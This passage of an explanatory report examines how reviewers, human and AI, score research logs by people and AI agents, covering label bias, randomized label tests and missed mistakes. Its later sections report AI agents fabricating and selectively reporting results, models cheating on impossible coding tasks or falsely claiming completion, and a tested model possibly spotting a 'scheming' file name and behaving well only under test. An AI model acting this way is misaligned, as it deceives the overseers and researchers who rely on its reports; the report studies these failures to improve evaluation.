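| Taste | A reviewer dislikes long lists of caveats. | No | Yes |
| Quality of the decisions | A researcher draws a general conclusion from a few failed tests. | No | No |

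Style normalization reduces the effect of a grader's taste in prose, but not the effect of their preference for a way of working, such as testing one idea at a time.

### Identical papers with different labels

*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment on research. The researchers took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, which requires a section on how the authors used AI, and replaced only the text of that section. The new text said that the authors had used no AI, that AI had helped with writing, code or research, that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments while the authors reviewed each step, or that AI had done everything. Six AI reviewers wrote 23,652 reviews, with ratings from 0 to 10.

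Statements that AI had only assisted made no significant difference to the ratings. The table shows the average change in rating when a paper's statement described a larger role for AI, compared with when the same paper stated that the authors had used no AI. Five of the reviewers are language models, which either gave only a rating or wrote a review first. The sixth, Jev, outputs probabilities instead of text, so its figures use the rating with the highest probability.

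| AI reviewer | Agent ran the experiments: rating only | Agent ran the experiments: after a review | AI did everything: rating only | AI did everything: after a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | −0.11* | – | −2.42* | – |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.45* | −0.22* |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.19* | −0.13* | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.14 | −0.03 | −4.12* | −0.51* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.09 | +0.03 | −0.42* | −0.47* |
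| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.48* | −0.32* | −0.52* | −0.43* |

*Statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Every reviewer lowered its rating when AI had done all the work, but only three did so significantly for the supervised agent. The penalties were usually smaller when the reviewer wrote a review before scoring, with the largest reduction for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If people behave similarly, asking human reviewers to give reasons before they score might reduce the label effect, but this experiment can't show that.

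Small average penalties can matter when papers are close in quality. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4% of papers based on one AI reviewer's rating. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave only ratings, a statement disclosing an agent's role lowered scores by 0.19 points on average. But if only one accepted paper included the statement, its chance of rejection rose by 18 percentage points more than it would from a second review alone.

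Whether such a penalty is unfair depends on what the reviewer can check. A reader of a finished paper has some reason to be suspicious of AI work. The two systems that Luo and colleagues tested reported their experiments selectively. They also fabricated results, which took a lot of detective work to discover, according to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*. Of the 135 AI-generated papers in *Into the Unknown*, 114 had research integrity problems, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers*. Leysen and colleagues reply that a reviewer who has doubts should examine the evidence, code and data, and that their AI reviewers lowered the rating without checking anything. Their reply is stronger for whole logs, which give reviewers much more to check.

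### How people react to the label

Leysen and colleagues know of no study that tests whether a statement about AI use, by itself, changes a human reviewer's rating. The most closely related evidence is mixed.

In Haverals (2025), *The human-authorship halo*, 556 people and 13 AI models compared passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with versions generated by GPT-4. The passages had no labels, correct labels, or swapped labels. Both groups favored passages labeled as human-written, the models more strongly than the people. They also judged the same features of a text in opposite ways depending on who they thought had written it.

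*Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable effect of this kind. Its 254 participants each read a story of about 200 words that was labeled as human-written or AI-written, or had no author given. The label made little difference to ratings of creativity, originality or enjoyment. It did change how long people thought the story had taken to write, and those who thought more effort had gone into the story enjoyed it more. That could matter for research logs, because a reviewer might give a person more credit than an agent for running the same 40 experiments.

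Research texts have produced mixed results too. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) treats whether a scientific abstract is attributed to a person or an AI as a possible source of bias, like the author's institution. Leysen and colleagues summarize it as finding that decisions to accept the abstracts did not depend on whether the text was AI-generated. They also summarize *LLM or Human?* by Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in which machine-learning experts rated abstracts written by people, generated by a language model, or edited by one. Experts who were told which was which gave all three kinds higher ratings than experts who had to guess. But in *Penalizing Transparency?* by Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025), a line saying that AI tools had helped with a news article slightly lowered its ratings.

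None of these experiments used anything like a five-day research log, and the readers of the stories weren't experts judging work in their own field. The results are a reason to measure the label effect in each study, because neither its size nor its direction is predictable.

### Language models and AI prose

Unlike people, language models may favor AI text even when nobody tells them who wrote it. Leysen and colleagues review several examples. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-REVal* that AI reviewers rated papers written by language models higher than papers by people. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) found in *AI–AI Bias* that models preferred model-written descriptions to human ones of the same items. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models also favor their own output. Together with the AI reviewers'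 higher scores for AI physics proposals, these findings make a real preference for AI prose likely.

If one group's work is better, its higher scores can look like grader bias. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) studied real conference reviews in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*. Reviews written with AI help seemed more lenient toward papers written with AI help, but the leniency disappeared once the analysis controlled for the papers' quality.

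A grading model's preference for AI prose and its penalty for the AI label can also cancel out. If the model adds half a point to AI text for its style and subtracts half a point for the label, its average scores will look fair. If the organizers then remove the label, the penalty disappears and AI text scores half a point too high.

For this reason, organizers shouldn't use a language model's scores as a neutral standard for correcting human reviewers. Models also miss many mistakes in records of research. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested language models on records and reports from agents that search the web and write up what they find. The researchers inserted one mistake into each record or report and checked whether a model scored the original higher than the altered version. Even the best models did so less than 55% of the time. Ties counted as failures, so this isn't quite the same as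 guessing, but in almost half the cases the mistake did not lower the score.

### Randomizing the label

The most direct way to measure the label effect is to show the same log to different reviewers with different labels, chosen at random. In the running example, the 16 reviewers have to stay blinded, so the organizers recruit a second group for this test:

1. They add one line to the top of each converted log, stating that either a human researcher or an AI agent did the work.
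2. Each of the 24 logs gets two reviews with the human label and two with the AI label. Nobody sees the same log twice.
3. Every reviewer grades as many logs with one label as with the other.
4. After scoring, reviewers report whether they believed the label on each log.

Half of these labels are false, so the reviewers have to agree to some deception. Before they start, the organizers tell them that the study examines the review process, that some of the background information may be wrong, and that they will learn the truth at the end. In the debriefing, the organizers tell each reviewer which labels were false and why, and offer to delete that reviewer's scores. The people who did the research also need to agree in advance, since a reviewer may read their work labeled as an AI's.

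The warning may weaken the test, because reviewers who know that some information is wrong may ignore the label. If the organizers don't want to deceive anyone, they can put correct labels on half the copies and no label on the rest. This shows how the AI label changes scores for AI logs and how the human label changes scores for human logs. But it can't show how reviewers would score a person's log if they thought it came from an agent.

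A label test needs many reviews. Given the earlier estimate of how much reviewers disagree about the same log, 96 extra reviews would reliably detect a label effect only if it were about 1 point or more on the ten-point scale. Detecting an effect of half a point would take about 320. The average penalties for the supervised agent in Leysen and colleagues' table are all below half a point, so a test the size of the running example could easily miss an effect like theirs.

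At three hours per log, 320 reviews would take 960 hours. The organizers could instead randomize the label on single decisions from the logs. At ten minutes each, 320 reviews would take about 53 hours. However, the label might have a larger or smaller effect when people read a whole project.

### Splitting a gap of 1.3 points

Suppose that an open review with correct labels gives the human logs an average of 6.2 and the AI logs an average of 4.9. The agents are 1.3 points behind. To find out how much of this comes from the label, the organizers randomize the labels and get these invented results:

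| | Human label | AI label | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human logs | 6.2 | 5.7 | −0.5 |
| AI logs | 5.4 | 4.9 | −0.5 |
| AI logs minus human logs | −0.8 | −0.8 | |

With the same label on both, the AI logs score 0.8 points lower than the human logs. Changing the label from human to AI lowers the score of either kind of log by 0.5 points. The original gap of −1.3 points is therefore the sum of −0.8 from the work and −0.5 from the label.

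This calculation assumes that the two effects are additive, meaning that the AI label lowers every kind of log by the same amount. They might not be. The results could just as well look like this:

| | Human label | AI label | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human logs | 6.2 | 6.0 | −0.2 |
| AI logs | 5.7 | 4.9 | −0.8 |
| AI logs minus human logs | −0.5 | −1.1 | |

The gap in the open review is still −1.3, and the average effects are still −0.8 for the work and −0.5 for the label. But the label now lowers the scores of AI logs four times as much as those of human logs. The difference between the two kinds of work also more than doubles when reviewers think an AI did both, so no single number describes the gap due to the work.

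Real label effects appear to vary between papers. When Gemini 4 Argon gave only ratings, it lowered its rating for 44 of Leysen and colleagues' papers after reading the agent statement, raised it for 8, and left the other 95 unchanged. Sharma and colleagues found that human reviewers gave weak papers lower ratings when the papers contained text that a detector attributed to AI, but found no such drop for strong papers. If reviewers hold AI authorship against a log mainly when they already see faults in it, the weaker arm's ratings will fall more.

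The organizers should therefore report all four averages. But 96 reviews would be too few to distinguish between the two tables, because the effect of the label differs between the arms by 0.6 points in the second table, and the margin of error on that difference would be about 1.4 points.

The −0.8 attributed to the work also includes any difference in how much reviewers like the two writing styles. To measure that difference, the organizers could give some reviewers a version of the log rewritten in different prose, with the same decisions.

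### Why authorship guesses can't correct the scores

Randomized labels take a lot of resources, so organizers may be tempted to use the authorship guesses they already have. For example, they might compare human and AI logs among reviews where the reviewer guessed "AI," do the same where the reviewer guessed "human," and average the two differences. This seems to hold the reviewer's belief constant.

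A reviewer may guess "AI" because the research was bad. Suppose there is no label effect and the logs contain no other clue to their authors. Serious mistakes occur in 3 of the 12 human logs and 6 of the 12 AI logs. Reviewers score logs with a serious mistake at 4 and the rest at 7. They expect agents to make more mistakes than people, so when asked afterwards who wrote each log, they guess "AI" for every log with a serious mistake and "human" for the others.

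| Reviewer's guess | Human logs | AI logs | AI logs minus human logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Human" | 7.0 (36 reviews) | 7.0 (24 reviews) | 0 |
| "AI" | 4.0 (12 reviews) | 4.0 (24 reviews) | 0 |
| All reviews | 6.25 | 5.5 | −0.75 |

The people made better decisions, and the unadjusted gap of −0.75 is correct. Adjusting for the graders' guesses about authorship removes the gap, because the graders based both their guesses and their scores on the same mistakes.

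Keeping only the reviewers who guessed wrong would be even worse. They gave human logs an average score of 4 and AI logs an average of 7, so the agents would seem 3 points better.

But biased reviewers could produce the same table. Suppose every log deserves a 7, and reviewers take off 3 points whenever a leftover phrase makes them suspect an AI. They suspect an AI in half the reviews of AI logs and a quarter of the reviews of human logs. The whole gap is then bias, and adjusting for the guesses gives the right answer. The scores and guesses can't show which explanation is true. The reviewers' reasons and their answers about when they became suspicious may help, but people don't always know why they gave a score.

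Asking for the guess before the score wouldn't solve this, because reviewers have still read the log and seen its mistakes by then.

Reviewers' guesses can still help estimate how large the bias could be, if a randomized test has measured the label effect. Suppose reviewers call 60% of AI logs AI and 33% of human logs AI, a difference of 27 percentage points. If believing that an AI did the work lowers a log's score by 0.5 points, recognition would add about 0.27 × 0.5, or 0.14 points, to the gap between the arms, which is about a sixth of a blinded gap of 0.8. The estimate assumes that the label lowers every log's score by the same amount and that suspecting an AI affects scores no more than reading a label does. It will tend to be too high if some reviewers guessed "AI" only because they had already found the work poor.

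### Mistakes that fair reviewers miss

Even unbiased reviewers can score agents too high if they miss more of the agents' mistakes than of the human researchers'. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to expect reviewers to miss more of the agents' mistakes. The paper is about AI safety research, but both arguments apply to other research that is hard to check.

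Bowkis and colleagues first argue that training leaves models with mistakes that reviewers tend to overlook. Developers train models partly on human ratings, which discourages the mistakes that raters notice but not the ones they miss. Human researchers also want to impress reviewers, but Bowkis and colleagues think agents face stronger pressure to produce work that looks right.

They also argue that agents make mistakes a person wouldn't, and reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent testing whether a model secretly pursues its own goals might put the word "scheming" in the name of the test file. If the model being tested can see the name, it may detect the test and behave well. The common record could hide this mistake completely, because the organizers delete file paths to protect the blinding. They should keep any file name that could have affected an experiment.

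So far this claim rests mostly on argument rather than measurement. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests in which models faced impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Those tests show that models sometimes misrepresent their work, but not that expert reviewers would fail to notice.

Kirgis and colleagues' study offers some evidence against the argument. The experts easily found serious faults in the agents' papers. When the team searched the logs and code, it found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results. In five cases, a helper agent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught it each time. This is only mildly reassuring, because neither the experts nor the team could report mistakes they had missed.

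The problem could also be worse for the AI arm as a whole than for any single log. The 12 human logs come from 12 people with different weaknesses, but the 12 AI logs all come from one model, which may repeat the same mistake. If reviewers tend to miss that mistake, all 12 scores will be too high, and adding more questions won't average the error away.

Organizers can plant mistakes in the logs to test whether reviewers catch human and AI errors equally well. Some mistakes should be typical of people, such as forgetting to switch a setting back, and others typical of agents, such as citing an experiment that never ran. If reviewers catch most of the human mistakes but few of the agent ones, the scores for the AI logs are probably too high. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a tougher version, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to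 find them with AI help.

The organizers can also check the research itself. In the running example, they could repeat the main experiment from each log with new random seeds, without looking at the reviewers' scores. Suppose the two arms received the same average score, but 9 of the 12 human findings replicated and only 6 of the 12 AI findings did. That would suggest that reviewers had missed problems in the AI logs, though with so few findings the difference could be chance. A failed repeat doesn't prove that the researcher made a bad decision. Someone who reported an uncertain result as uncertain may have judged the evidence correctly, so the organizers should compare the result of each repeat with how confident the researcher said they were.
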